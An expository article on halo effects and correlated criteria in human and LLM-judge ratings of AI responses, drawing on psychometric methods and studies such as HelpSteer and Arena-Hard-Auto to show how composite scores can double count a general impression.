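In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a design for measuring several qualities with several methods and comparing the correlations. For AI responses, the methods can be different raters. For example, two raters could score the same responses for helpfulness and honesty.

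| Scores compared (invented data) | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One rater, different criteria | 0.72 |
| Different raters, same criterion | 0.40 |
| Different raters, different criteria | 0.32 |

Here, one rater's scores for honesty and helpfulness correlate more strongly than two raters' honesty scores. The reverse would be true if the ratings measured what their names suggest. Knowing who gave a score helps predict it more than knowing which quality it was for.

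The bottom row helps to divide up the 0.72. One rater's private liking for a response can't affect another rater's scores, so it contributes nothing to the 0.32. If private impressions are unrelated to quality, they account for the remaining 0.40, more than half of the raw correlation. Dividing 0.32 by the agreement between raters on a single criterion, which is also 0.40, gives an estimated correlation of 0.80 between the true qualities. So these ratings contain a large halo effect, and helpful responses also tend to be honest.

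The correction for unreliability can give an impossible result if it uses the wrong measure of reliability. In this comparison, the same rater's repeated scores gave a reliability of 0.8 and a corrected correlation of 0.90. Using the agreement between raters instead would give 0.72 / 0.40 = 1.8, which is impossible for a correlation. This happens because the halo effect remains in the numerator but is treated as noise in the denominator.

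This test doesn't remove a bias that both raters share. Suppose both reward length, and length accounts for 0.20 of both the 0.40 and the 0.32. Real quality then accounts for only 0.20 and 0.12, so the true correlation is 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.60 rather than 0.80. The table can't reveal this, because a shared bias looks the same as true covariance. Overlapping definitions have the same effect if both raters follow the same instructions. Adding raters won't help if they all share the bias, and two runs of one model judge are closer to one rater scoring twice than to two raters.

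The test is therefore stronger when the raters are unlike each other, such as a person and a model judge, although both may rate long answers higher. A developer can also compare only responses of similar length, but this removes any real benefit of length from the comparison too.

Another version of the design gives each rater only one criterion to score. Lai, Wolfe and Vickers, in *Differentiation of Illusory and True Halo in Writing Scores*, had four groups of raters each score student essays on one criterion, while a fifth group scored them on several. A rater who scores only organization can still be swayed by good grammar, but that rater's personal impression can't make scores on two criteria correlate, because different raters gave those scores. Higher correlations between criteria in the fifth group's scores therefore suggest a halo effect, and Lai and colleagues found evidence of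 one.

### Residual halo

When many raters each score a different selection of responses, direct comparison becomes awkward, because one rater may be stricter or may have drawn weaker responses. Many-facet Rasch models deal with this. Eckes (2009), in *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement*, describes them as an extension of a basic model of test-takers and questions to further variables, such as raters and scoring criteria. A common form is

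$$\ln\frac{P_{nijm}}{P_{nij(m-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \lambda_j - \tau_m.$$

The left side is the log odds that rater $j$ gives response $n$ a mark of $m$ rather than $m-1$ on criterion $i$. These odds rise with the response's quality $\theta_n$ and fall with the criterion's difficulty $\delta_i$, the rater's severity $\lambda_j$ and the difficulty $\tau_m$ of the step from $m-1$ to $m$.

The fitted model gives an expected mark for every combination of response, criterion and rater. The residual is the actual mark minus the expected mark. The table shows one rater's marks for two responses.

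| Invented data | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A, expected mark | 3.2 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Response A, actual mark | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Response A, residual | +0.8 | +1.0 | +0.9 |
| Response B, expected mark | 3.9 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| Response B, actual mark | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Response B, residual | −0.9 | −0.7 | −0.6 |

The rater scored response A higher than the model predicted on every criterion, and response B lower. General generosity doesn't explain this, because the model already adjusts for the rater's severity. If the pattern continues over many responses, the rater's residuals correlate across criteria, and this correlation is the residual halo.

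A pattern in the residuals can appear without a halo effect, because the model gives each response a single quality. A response that is helpful and honest but dangerous will get positive residuals on two criteria and a negative one on the third from every competent rater. Only a pattern peculiar to one rater suggests that the rater's own impression of the response influenced the marks. The model can also miss a bias that all the raters share, because it estimates quality from their marks. If they all overrate confident answers, confidence becomes part of the estimated quality and the residuals look normal.

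Eckes and Jin (2022) report that most statistics based on these models, including fit statistics based on residuals, often fail to give conclusive evidence of halo. Simpler statistics are no better at separating the causes. One measures how much a rater's marks for a single response vary across criteria. A small spread can result from halo, but also from a response that is equally good in every respect.

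*A mixture Rasch facets model for rater's illusory halo effects* (Jin and Chiu, 2022) presents a model that sorts raters into those who show a halo effect and those who don't. In simulations, where the correct sorting is known, the model identified the halo raters accurately as long as each rater had assessed enough people. Real ratings come with no such answer to check against, so the accuracy of the sorting depends on how well the model's assumptions match the way halo raters actually behave.

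### How the choice of responses changes the result

All these statistics depend on the set of responses as well as the raters. For example, the two raters from the earlier table could rate responses of more similar quality, with a quarter of the original variance in true quality, while their private impressions and random errors stay the same.

| Scores compared (invented data) | All responses | Similar responses |
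|---|---|---|
| One rater, different criteria | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Different raters, same criterion | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Different raters, different criteria | 0.32 | 0.11 |

The correlation within one rater hardly changes, but the halo effect now accounts for 83% of it, up from 56%. This share rises because there is less real difference between the responses, not because either rater has become worse. Results from a pool of very strong and very weak models are therefore weak evidence about ratings of responses from models at the same level, which developers often need to compare.

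*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) demonstrates the problem for reliability. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a ten-point checklist and a known correct verdict on every point. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave usable verdicts on 180 answers and misjudged 4.72% of the points. KR-20, the version of alpha for yes-or-no scores, was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A perfect judge would have had nearly the same KR-20, so the low figure is not evidence that the judge was poor.

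In simulations with the same error rate, Zhu raised KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by making the answers differ more in quality. The pattern of errors also mattered. Random errors at the judge's actual rates would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.47, but the judge tended to make several errors on the same answer, which made its verdicts more consistent with one another and raised the coefficient to 0.52. A halo effect can raise alpha in the same way. The study used a single judge and artificial answers, and the usable answers covered only 13 questions, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Zhu's main recommendation still applies widely. It is to compute the coefficient on correct verdicts as well as on the judge's, and to report how much the responses vary.

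Pooling responses to different prompts can create a correlation that doesn't exist within any single prompt. Suppose two answers to an easy prompt get 5 and 4 for helpfulness, and 4 and 5 for honesty. Two answers to a hard prompt get 2 and 1 for helpfulness, and 1 and 2 for honesty. Within each prompt, the more helpful answer is the less honest one, a correlation of −1. Across all four answers the correlation is 0.8, because answers to the easy prompt scored higher on both criteria. Training usually compares answers to the same prompt, so the correlation within prompts is the relevant one. A developer can find it by subtracting each prompt's average score on each criterion before computing the correlation.

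Another problem is that correlations between criteria are imprecise when few models are scored. In *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026) scored seven models on four benchmarks for six qualities, including correctness, consistency and the coherence of the reasoning steps. This gave them 28 observations, which they note are not fully independent because the same models and benchmarks recur. Coherence had a correlation of −0.08 with correctness, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.44 to 0.29. The data can't rule out a moderate correlation in either direction, so the lack of a significant correlation is weak evidence that the two criteria are distinct.

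The same study shows how scores can correlate because they share a calculation. Şenol and colleagues measured correctness by extracting the final answer and checking it against the right one. They first measured consistency by checking whether a model repeated the same text, which gave scores near zero whenever a model reworded its answer. They then compared the extracted answers instead, and consistency correlated with correctness at 0.928. Efficiency correlated with correctness at 0.917, as expected, because its formula includes the correctness score. Changing the scoring software can therefore change how distinct two criteria appear, even if the models' responses stay the same.

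To look for this kind of dependence, Şenol and colleagues used partial correlation, which estimates how two scores would correlate if a third were held constant:

$$r_{12\cdot 3} = \frac{r_{12} - r_{13}\,r_{23}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{13}^2)(1 - r_{23}^2)}}.$$

Consistency and efficiency correlated at 0.874. Holding correctness constant reduced this to 0.153, and Şenol and colleagues concluded that the two scores mostly share a dependence on correctness and are not redundant as a pair. But correctness is also one of the six qualities in the composite score, so if consistency and efficiency both largely follow it, adding all three counts correctness several times. Şenol and colleagues give this as their reason for weighting consistency at only 0.10 in a scheme that weights correctness at 0.50, but their balanced scheme still weights all six qualities equally.

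## Correlations in human ratings

Psychologists have argued for decades about how much of the correlation in people's ratings is error. Thorndike saw the pattern in a 1915 study of employees at two large corporations, before he found it among army officers. Estimates of the employees' intelligence, industry, technical skill and reliability correlated very highly and very evenly. Later researchers divided such correlation into "true halo", the true covariance between traits, and "illusory halo", which the rater adds. The same question applies to public ratings of AI responses, which provide less information for answering it.

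### The dispute over job performance ratings

For most of the twentieth century, researchers regarded halo as a common, harmful error that inflated correlations. *Toward understanding and quantifying halo in students' evaluation of teaching* (Michela, 2022) describes a widely cited 1981 review in which Cooper expected the least halo where criteria are specific and descriptive. By that standard, asking students whether they can hear the lecturer should produce less halo than asking whether the explanations are clear. Helpfulness and honesty are both fairly abstract, so ratings of them would also be more prone to halo.

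Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993) reviewed the research in *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* and concluded that every major element of the older view was wrong or problematic. Studies had not separated true from illusory halo, and the consequences of halo errors were often unclear. They suggested that applied researchers stop using halo statistics as outcome measures. As Michela notes, they also said that halo might improve supervisors' ratings, because supervisors know the job and the worker well. Their overall impression of a worker could be more accurate than a separate guess about a quality they have rarely seen.

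Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2005), in *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?*, tried to measure both kinds of halo by pooling 90 years of studies that reported correlations between rated aspects of job performance. Viswesvaran and Ones (2000), in *Perspectives on Models of Job Performance*, describe an earlier analysis. Viswesvaran had collected 486 performance measures from published articles, and two people independently sorted them into ten dimensions, such as productivity, leadership and interpersonal competence. The analysis covered more than 300 studies and included correlations within one rater's scores and between different raters' scores. Comparing the two kinds of correlation exposes raters' private impressions. The ten dimensions shared over 50% of their variance.

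In the 2005 analysis, Viswesvaran and colleagues found that halo inflated the correlations by 33% in supervisors' ratings and by 63% in peers' ratings. If these are relative increases, a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as about 0.67 in a supervisor's ratings and 0.82 in a peer's. But after they controlled for halo and three other sources of measurement error, a general factor still accounted for 60% of the variance. Halo specific to individual raters was therefore large, but it did not explain most of the general factor. The analysis does less to rule out biases that raters share, such as a belief in a worker's good reputation.

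The 60% describes performance as the statistical model estimates it, and raw ratings are much noisier. *Selection tests work better than we think they do*, a commentary on hiring research, cites 27.4% as the general factor's share of the uncorrected correlations between raters. It also cites a study by Scullen and colleagues (2000), which attributed only 21% to 25% of the variance in ratings to the person being rated and an average of 58% to the idiosyncrasies of individual raters. A sum of raw ratings therefore reflects a good deal about the raters as well as performance.

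Even if a general factor is real, the separate ratings aren't redundant. Viswesvaran and Ones point out that what is specific to each dimension can still be useful, for example in designing training. An employer who wants to improve customer service needs to know about employees' interpersonal competence, however strongly it correlates with productivity.

### Why stronger halo can go with weaker correlations

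Researchers also disputed whether the correlation in ratings follows the true correlation. Murphy and Reynolds (1988), in *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, showed people sets of videotapes in which the true correlation between qualities varied widely. The true correlation had only a small effect on the correlation in the ratings, and only extreme differences reliably changed it. People overestimated the correlation only when the true one was small.

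Solomonson and Lance (1997), in *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error*, found no relationship between the true correlation and the strength of the raters' halo error. This result and Murphy and Reynolds's can both hold, though they may seem to conflict. Suppose each rating is the sum of true quality (variance 1), the rater's general impression (variance 0.4) and noise (variance 0.6), and that the impression affects two criteria equally and is unrelated to true quality. The correlation between the ratings on the two criteria is then (true correlation + 0.4) / 2.

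| True correlation (invented data) | In ratings with no general impression | In ratings with a general impression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The impression has the same variance in each row. But the observed correlation is higher than the true correlation in the first row, equal to it in the second and lower in the third, where noise lowers the correlation more than the impression raises it. A psychologist who compared only the true and observed correlations in the third row would find "negative" halo. *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* reanalyses data from Murphy and Reynolds and from one other study, and supports the explanation that inaccurate ratings can make halo look negative even when it is present.

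*Halo and Performance Appraisal Research* (Balzer and Sulsky, 1992) found no agreed definition of halo. If halo means an inflated correlation, it appears only in the first row of the table, but if it means the influence of a general impression, it appears in all three. The second meaning matters for double counting because even in the third row, where the correlation isn't inflated, the impression enters both scores and can move a response up the ranking.

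A rater's halo varies with what is being rated, so a developer can't measure it once and then subtract it. Murphy and Anhalt (1992), in *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater*, tested whether raters who showed strong halo on one occasion showed it again on another. The stability coefficient averaged only .20 when the people being rated behaved differently the second time, and .18 when both the people and their behaviour changed. Stability was moderate only when raters saw the same performances again. Measuring a rater's halo on one set of AI responses may therefore be of little use in predicting it on the next.

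### HelpSteer and HelpSteer2

HelpSteer and HelpSteer2, two datasets from the chip company Nvidia, contain human ratings of responses, from 0 to 4, on five criteria: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) define correctness as including all pertinent facts without errors, and coherence as consistency and clarity of expression. They chose the four criteria besides helpfulness as qualities that make a response helpful, so some correlation with helpfulness was intended. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) kept the criteria but changed much of the procedure.

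| | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 37,120 | 21,362 |
| Raters | About 200, in the US | About 1,000, in the US |
| Raters per response | One | At least three |
| Source of the responses | One model | Several models, and people for 5.9% |
| Average response length | 497 characters | 1,493 characters |

Both datasets are dated, because the models that wrote the responses are much weaker than current ones. The next table gives each criterion's correlation with helpfulness. The last two columns show how many extra marks for helpfulness went with one extra mark on the criterion, on average. These figures were calculated from the published correlations and standard deviations.

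| | Correlation, HelpSteer | Correlation, HelpSteer2 | Extra helpfulness marks, HelpSteer | Extra helpfulness marks, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

The correlation between coherence and helpfulness fell from 0.63 to 0.50, although each mark of coherence went with a larger difference in helpfulness than before. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to the distribution of the scores. The newer models nearly always wrote coherently, so the average coherence score rose from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 4 and its standard deviation shrank from 0.77 to 0.65. When almost every response is coherent, coherence can explain little of why some are more helpful than others, an effect known as restricted range. Helpfulness also became more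 varied, with its standard deviation rising from 0.98 to 1.27. If one mark of coherence had still gone with 0.81 marks of helpfulness, these changes in spread alone would have lowered the correlation to 0.41. The fall is therefore not a sign that raters had learned to separate the two criteria.

Restricted range also affects older ratings of machine-written summaries. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) shows that people rating summaries in the SummEval dataset gave the top mark of 5 for consistency 89% of the time and for fluency 88% of the time. Any correlation with these scores therefore depends heavily on the few summaries with lower marks. The same will be true of harmlessness ratings if most prompts are innocuous.

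The change in verbosity has a different cause, since the extra helpfulness per mark of verbosity also fell, from 0.27 to 0.10. Wang and colleagues conclude that length and detail influenced the raters less. That is possible, but responses had also become three times as long on average. An extra sentence of detail may improve a short answer more than one that is already thorough, in which case even an unbiased rater would reward added detail less in the longer responses.

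Correctness and helpfulness ratings were nearly interchangeable in HelpSteer2. The rise in their correlation from 0.85 to 0.94 may partly reflect the wider mix of models, which made responses more varied in correctness. Filtering could also have contributed. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar sets of ratings for each response and dropped samples whose helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points. Raters seem especially likely to disagree about responses that are correct but of doubtful use, so the filter may have removed some cases where the two ratings would have differed.

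The agreement figures show a faint sign of halo. After filtering, agreement between two raters was about 0.79 on both helpfulness and correctness, where 1 is perfect agreement. If the final scores are averages over three raters, their reliability is about 0.92. The correlation between helpfulness and correctness scores would then be at most 0.92 if rating errors were random and unrelated across the two criteria, but it was 0.94. This suggests that raters who misjudged a response tended to err in the same direction on both criteria. However, the gap is small and could be due to differences between the measures of agreement and correlation.

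### The missing correlations

The summary tables in both papers give correlations with helpfulness but not those between the other attributes, such as correctness and coherence. For HelpSteer, other published figures make it possible to estimate the correlation between those two. Wang and colleagues report that correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together account for 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness. Correctness alone accounts for 72.7%, the square of its correlation with helpfulness. Coherence therefore explains almost no further variance once correctness is known, even though it correlates with helpfulness at 0.63. This is possible only if the correlation between correctness and coherence is between about 0.69 and 0.79.

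Scores for clarity and correctness overlapped heavily, even though the two are defined quite differently. The model may have written clearly when it knew the answer, or raters may have trusted clear writing. For HelpSteer2, we can infer only that the correlation between clarity and correctness is between 0.18 and 0.76 if all we know is how each correlates with helpfulness. A developer who needs the exact figure can compute it from the public data.

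Low correlations between other ratings don't rule out a halo effect on correctness ratings. Volunteers for Open Assistant, another public dataset, rated responses for quality, creativity and humour. Wang and colleagues report that quality correlated with creativity at 0.34 and with humour at −0.10. Raters who like a response have little reason to call it funny or verbose, because neither is always a merit, but they could easily overrate its correctness, which is.

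### Honesty and safety

Neither HelpSteer dataset has an honesty rating, and correctness is a poor substitute. A response that admits it can't answer may be honest but not very helpful, so the correlation between honesty and helpfulness could be well below the 0.94 between correctness and helpfulness. The raters did not score harmlessness either, though in HelpSteer2 they flagged unsafe content.

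*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) is a possible source of the missing correlations. It covers 1,500 people from many countries, including samples that match the US and UK populations, and focuses on prompts about values and controversial subjects. Participants rated individual attributes of the models' behaviour, and each rating is linked to an anonymous rater ID. An analyst can use these IDs to look for raters whose attribute scores all rise and fall together, but would also need other people's ratings of the same responses to separate those raters' private impressions from real quality.

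*SHARD* (2026), which presents a method for training models to be both safe and helpful, includes a small test with human raters to check a model judge, Gemma 4 31B. Three crowdworkers saw each pair of responses, without knowing which model wrote which, and chose which was more helpful and, separately, which was more harmless, with ties allowed. The judge agreed with the human majority on helpfulness in 76% of cases. The three raters each gave a different answer on helpfulness for only one of 50 pairs.

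The same design could show how often the more helpful response is also the more harmless one, but 50 pairs would give only a rough answer. A correlation of 0.3, for example, would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.53. SHARD's crowdworkers also did not judge honesty. The size of the correlations between human ratings of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness therefore remains uncertain, and the 0.94 from HelpSteer2 can't be used as an estimate of them.

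### Ratings of footballers

Ratings with a strong common component can still contain several distinct judgements. In *Beyond Unidimensionality*, Sharma and Basnet (2026) analysed ratings of 9,669 professional footballers. Experts at the games company EA Sports had scored each player from 0 to 100 on 28 attributes, such as dribbling, sprint speed, vision and marking. The first principal component, the weighted sum of attributes that captures the most variance, explained 40.6% of the variance. Using parallel analysis, Sharma and Basnet kept four components, which together explained 77.5%.

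Each player also had an overall rating. In players whom Sharma and Basnet had left out when fitting the model, the first component predicted only 26% to 30% of the variance in this rating, whereas all 28 attributes together predicted 81.4%. A model that uses all the attributes should do well, because EA Sports builds the overall rating from them. Still, the comparison shows that reducing the attributes to one number would lose much of what goes into the overall rating.

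Dribbling, ball control and long shots contributed most to the first component, while defensive skills contributed little or lowered a player's score. A club that treated this component as overall quality would undervalue good defenders. A developer could make the same mistake with AI responses by treating the first component of their ratings as "quality" when most of the criteria are about thoroughness and style.

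The football ratings correlate less than HelpSteer2's partly because of how the studies were designed, so the lower correlations don't show that the football experts were better raters. The experts scored many specific skills, and a slow player can be an excellent passer, whereas an incorrect answer is seldom much help. Sharma and Basnet also say that their data can't separate real links between abilities from the effects of training or the evaluators' thinking.

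### Limits of observational data

Student ratings of teachers show how little researchers can conclude from correlations alone. In studies that Michela compares, the typical correlation between survey questions ranged from 0.38 to 0.80, partly because some questionnaires contain more similar questions than others. In one of these studies, by Cannon and Cipriani, the first of five factors explained 97% of the variance that the questions shared. Michela rearranged the same factors into three correlated ones, covering the wider degree programme, practical organization, and the students' interest and motivation. The data fit either one broad opinion or three related ones, and neither version shows how much of the correlation reflects real relationships between the qualities being rated.

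Cannon and Cipriani argued that halo does little harm if a university only wants to tell good teachers from bad ones. Michela objects that this assumes students' general impressions reflect good teaching. Among 29 psychology instructors, average student ratings correlated at 0.64 with how sociable the instructors' colleagues found them. Sociable instructors might also teach better, but Michela cites reviews that found students' ratings unrelated to how much they learn. Similarly, halo may do little damage to a ranking of AI responses by composite score if the rater's general impression tracks what the developer values. But if that impression mostly tracks fluency, the composite score will count fluency several times.

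Researchers can test whether a general impression affects ratings by asking about something the rater can't know. Michela describes a study in which Serra and McNeely asked students how likely it was that their instructor owned a pet tiger or had tears with magical healing powers. Scores on these and similar questions correlated at 0.23 with the overall rating of the instructor. Teaching ability can hardly explain that correlation, but a habit of giving high marks to everything might. A developer could add a similar decoy question to a rating form for AI responses. A correlation with the decoy would show that something in the rater was raising scores, but not how much it raised the honesty score.

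The correlation of 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2 is just as ambiguous. More correct responses could really be more helpful, a halo effect could have influenced the ratings, or raters may have understood "helpful" to mean "correct". Distinguishing between these explanations requires changing the rating procedure, such as by assigning each criterion to different raters or adding a factual error to a response without changing its style.

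## Correlations in language-model judges' ratings

Model judges can score thousands of responses on every criterion at little cost, so studies of them often use far more ratings than studies of human raters. The correlations between model judges' scores on different criteria range from near zero to nearly perfect, partly because some researchers correlate the average scores of whole models and others correlate the scores of single responses.

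### Style and the overall verdict

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, studied judges on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. For each question, the judge compares a model's response with one from a fixed baseline, an early version of GPT-4, and gives one of five verdicts, from much better to much worse. Feuer and colleagues changed the instructions to make the judge first rate each pair on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, briefly justify each rating, and then give its overall verdict. They also told the judge not to mix criteria.

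The four judges were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now old. The table shows how strongly a model's score on each criterion correlated with its overall score, averaged over the judges.

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score | Standard deviation between judges |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 | 0.00 |
| Completeness | 0.963 | 0.04 |
| Correctness | 0.881 | 0.08 |
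| Safety | 0.727 | 0.15 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 | 0.13 |

For every judge, ranking the models by style gave the same order as ranking them by overall score. Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges given several criteria, but not told how to weight them, favour style and completeness.

The correlations are high partly because the models differed so much in capability, from the tiny OPT-125M to versions of GPT-4. But differences in capability alone don't explain why style correlated more strongly with the overall score than correctness did.

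Style may have determined the verdict, or the style score may have reflected how much the judge liked the response in general. The instructions defined good style as varied, creative and conversational, without long lists or stock introductions. Yet one small fine-tuned model beat GPT-4 with answers that Feuer and colleagues describe as verbose, didactic and blandly polite, which does not fit that definition well. The order of the criteria may also have contributed, because style came last, just before the verdict.

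Feuer and colleagues' groups of criteria also overlap. They use correctness and completeness to assess honesty, and completeness, style and conciseness to assess helpfulness. A composite score built from these groups would count completeness twice, even if the judge rated it without error.

### Correlations between single responses

In an appendix, Feuer and colleagues looked for factors behind the five criteria in 12,000 individual judgements by GPT-4o, leaving out the overall verdict. The first factor, which they named Quality, accounted for 41% of the variance, and correctness, completeness and style all loaded on it at about 0.8. A second factor, Accuracy, accounted for 12% and depended mainly on correctness. A third, Brevity, accounted for 11% and depended mainly on conciseness.

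The factors' names deserve little weight because many other sets of loadings would fit equally well. A three-factor model of five criteria has 12 free loadings but only ten correlations to estimate them from. The overlap between the criteria doesn't depend on which set of loadings is chosen. A model with this many free loadings should reproduce the original correlations almost exactly, so the correlations can be calculated from the published loadings.

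| | Completeness | Style | Safety | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.18 | −0.03 |
| Completeness | | 0.90 | 0.15 | −0.28 |
| Style | | | 0.14 | −0.29 |
| Safety | | | | −0.03 |

Correctness, completeness and style therefore overlap heavily even for single responses. If a developer standardized these five scores and added them with equal weights, those three criteria would account for 81% of the variance in the total, although they have 60% of the weight. Safety would account for 15% and conciseness for 4%. Conciseness contributes so little because responses that score well on it tend to score slightly worse on completeness and style.

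The correlation of 0.81 between correctness and style leaves about a third of the variance in one unexplained by the other. GPT-4o evidently gave some responses different marks for the two, either because of a real distinction or because of random error. GPT-4o's liking for a response could account for much of the correlation, because it gave all its ratings for a pair in a single reply.

Safety scores were only weakly related to the other criteria. The three factors together explained only 4% of the variance in safety scores, which Feuer and colleagues call troubling. A low correlation does not in itself cause double counting, and it could mean that the judge assessed safety independently. But the benchmark's questions are mostly about subjects such as programming, mathematics and business, where few responses are dangerous. Because the responses differ so little in safety, much of the variation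 in the scores may be noise.

### Model averages and single responses

The 4% and the correlation of 0.727 between safety and the overall score in the first table seem to conflict mainly because the first table compares whole models. Averaging removes much of the random error in single judgements and leaves the differences between models. The two figures also measure different relationships, and the first table averages over four judges.

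An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a tenth of the variance in both safety ratings and verdicts comes from the same difference between models, and the remaining nine tenths is unrelated noise. Across single responses, the two correlate at only 0.1. If each model answers 500 questions and the ratings are averaged, the noise shrinks to 1/500 of its former variance. The correlation between the averages is then

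$$r = \frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9/500} = 0.98.$$

Both results are correct, but they are useful for different purposes. The 0.98 correlation matters to someone compiling a leaderboard, who wants to know whether two criteria rank models differently. Someone using the ratings to train a model needs to know whether the criteria separate two responses to the same prompt, which the correlation doesn't show. In the example, the criteria almost always disagree at random about individual responses, yet they would look interchangeable on a leaderboard.

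Conversely, two scores may correlate within each model's responses, because the judge's overall preference for some answers raises both, but show little correlation between models if the models are about equally good. A developer should therefore report both the within-model and between-model correlations.

### High correlations with unexplained verdicts

In 2025, Feuer and colleagues returned to Arena-Hard-Auto with the same five criteria and four judges: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B. Averaged over the judges, the rank correlations between most pairs of criteria were above 0.93. Rank correlations compare the order of two sets of scores and ignore the distances between them.

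They also tested how well the five criterion scores predicted the overall verdict. They fitted one equation in which each criterion had a fixed weight, and another that added squares and products of the scores, so that the effect of one criterion could depend on another. The table shows the share of the variance in the verdicts that neither equation explained. Two of the judges could either write out their reasoning first or answer without it.

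| Judge | Unexplained, without reasoning | Unexplained, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% | |
| QwQ-32B | 60.0–60.6% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 87.4–90.5% | 70.8% |

These results are compatible because a judge's criterion scores can correlate strongly with one another and still predict its verdicts poorly. Suppose a judge bases all five scores on one general impression, and that impression accounts for only a quarter of the variance in its verdicts. The scores will correlate almost perfectly with one another but leave 75% of the variance in the verdicts unexplained. Adding a sixth criterion based on the same impression wouldn't help explain the rest.

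The unit of analysis could also explain part of the difference. The main text of the 2025 paper doesn't make clear whether the rank correlations compare models or single judgements, but the unexplained variance refers to single judgements. If the correlations compare models, correlations for single responses could be much lower, as they were for GPT-4o in the 2024 study.

Feuer and colleagues show how much aggregation matters. Arena-Hard-Auto converts individual verdicts into one rating per model, using a method like the Elo ratings in chess. After this conversion, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variance in the overall ratings. For GPT-4o-mini, whose converted ratings they show, the criteria left more than a quarter of the variance in the raw verdicts unexplained. They argue that the conversion hides uncertainty behind stable rankings. This is true for someone who needs to trust single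 verdicts, but removing random error is a reasonable aim when ranking models. Five criteria will also closely fit a small number of model ratings, whatever produced those ratings.

Feuer and colleagues treat unexplained variance as a departure from the rubric, but some of it may come from the judge following their instructions. They asked it to consider how much each criterion should matter for the subject before giving its verdict. If a judge therefore weights correctness heavily for mathematics and style heavily for a poem, an equation with the same weights for every question can't fully predict its verdicts.

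If all the criteria really correlated at 0.93 across single responses, different weights could account for only a small part of the 90% that DeepSeek-R1 left unexplained, because any two weighted averages of the criteria would correlate at 0.93 or more. Most of the 90% would have to come from random error or qualities outside the rubric. The researchers also introduced some error by recording "no preference" when they couldn't read a rating from a judge's response.

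A developer who trains on the sum of the criterion scores may therefore count one general impression five times. Training on the overall verdict avoids adding up the scores, but the verdict may depend on things that none of the criteria measure.

### Rubrics with narrower criteria

Broad criteria such as correctness and completeness are likely to overlap. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) examined longer rubrics with criteria such as whether a response states its main conclusion first or gives exact numbers. They compared rubrics from five existing methods with those from their own method, which extracts criteria from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The judge, DeepSeek-V3, scored UltraFeedback responses from 0 to 10 on each criterion.

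To estimate how many separate things a rubric measures, Roy and colleagues divide each eigenvalue of the table of covariances by the total, giving shares $p_1, \dots, p_K$ for $K$ criteria, and compute

$$\text{effective dimensions} = \exp\left(-\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j \ln p_j\right).$$

The result is $K$ if the criteria are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and 1 if they are all perfectly correlated. In the running example, where helpfulness and honesty correlate at 0.9 and harmlessness is uncorrelated with both, it is about 2.2 out of 3.

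The next table gives this figure for each rubric, along with the average absolute correlation between its criteria. The last column shows how often DeepSeek-V3, after reading the rubric, agreed with UltraFeedback's labels on which of two responses was better. Those labels derive from GPT-4's ratings, so this column doesn't measure agreement with people.

| Method | Criteria | Effective dimensions | Average correlation | Agreement with labels |
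|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 4 | 3 | 0.43 | 81.5% |
| Inverse CAI | 4 | 4 | 0.25 | 80.8% |
| CritiQ | 9 | 7 | 0.41 | 81.5% |
| Auto-Rubric | 20 | 10 | 0.08 | 81.9% |
| AutoRule | 25 | 18 | 0.26 | 82.1% |
| PReMISE, first version | 20 | 15 | 0.22 | 73.4% |

These correlations are far below those on Arena-Hard-Auto, probably in part because the criteria are narrower. AgentEval and CritiQ have the highest average correlations, and their criteria apply to the largest share of prompts (82% and 75%). A typical Auto-Rubric criterion applies to only 3% of prompts, and criteria that seldom apply to the same prompt have little chance to correlate.

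Low correlations don't guarantee many effective dimensions. Auto-Rubric's criteria are the least correlated, but the number of effective dimensions is only half the number of criteria. The formula uses covariances, so a criterion whose scores hardly vary adds almost nothing to the count, however distinct its meaning. The average correlation across 190 pairs of criteria can also be low even if a few criteria are duplicates.

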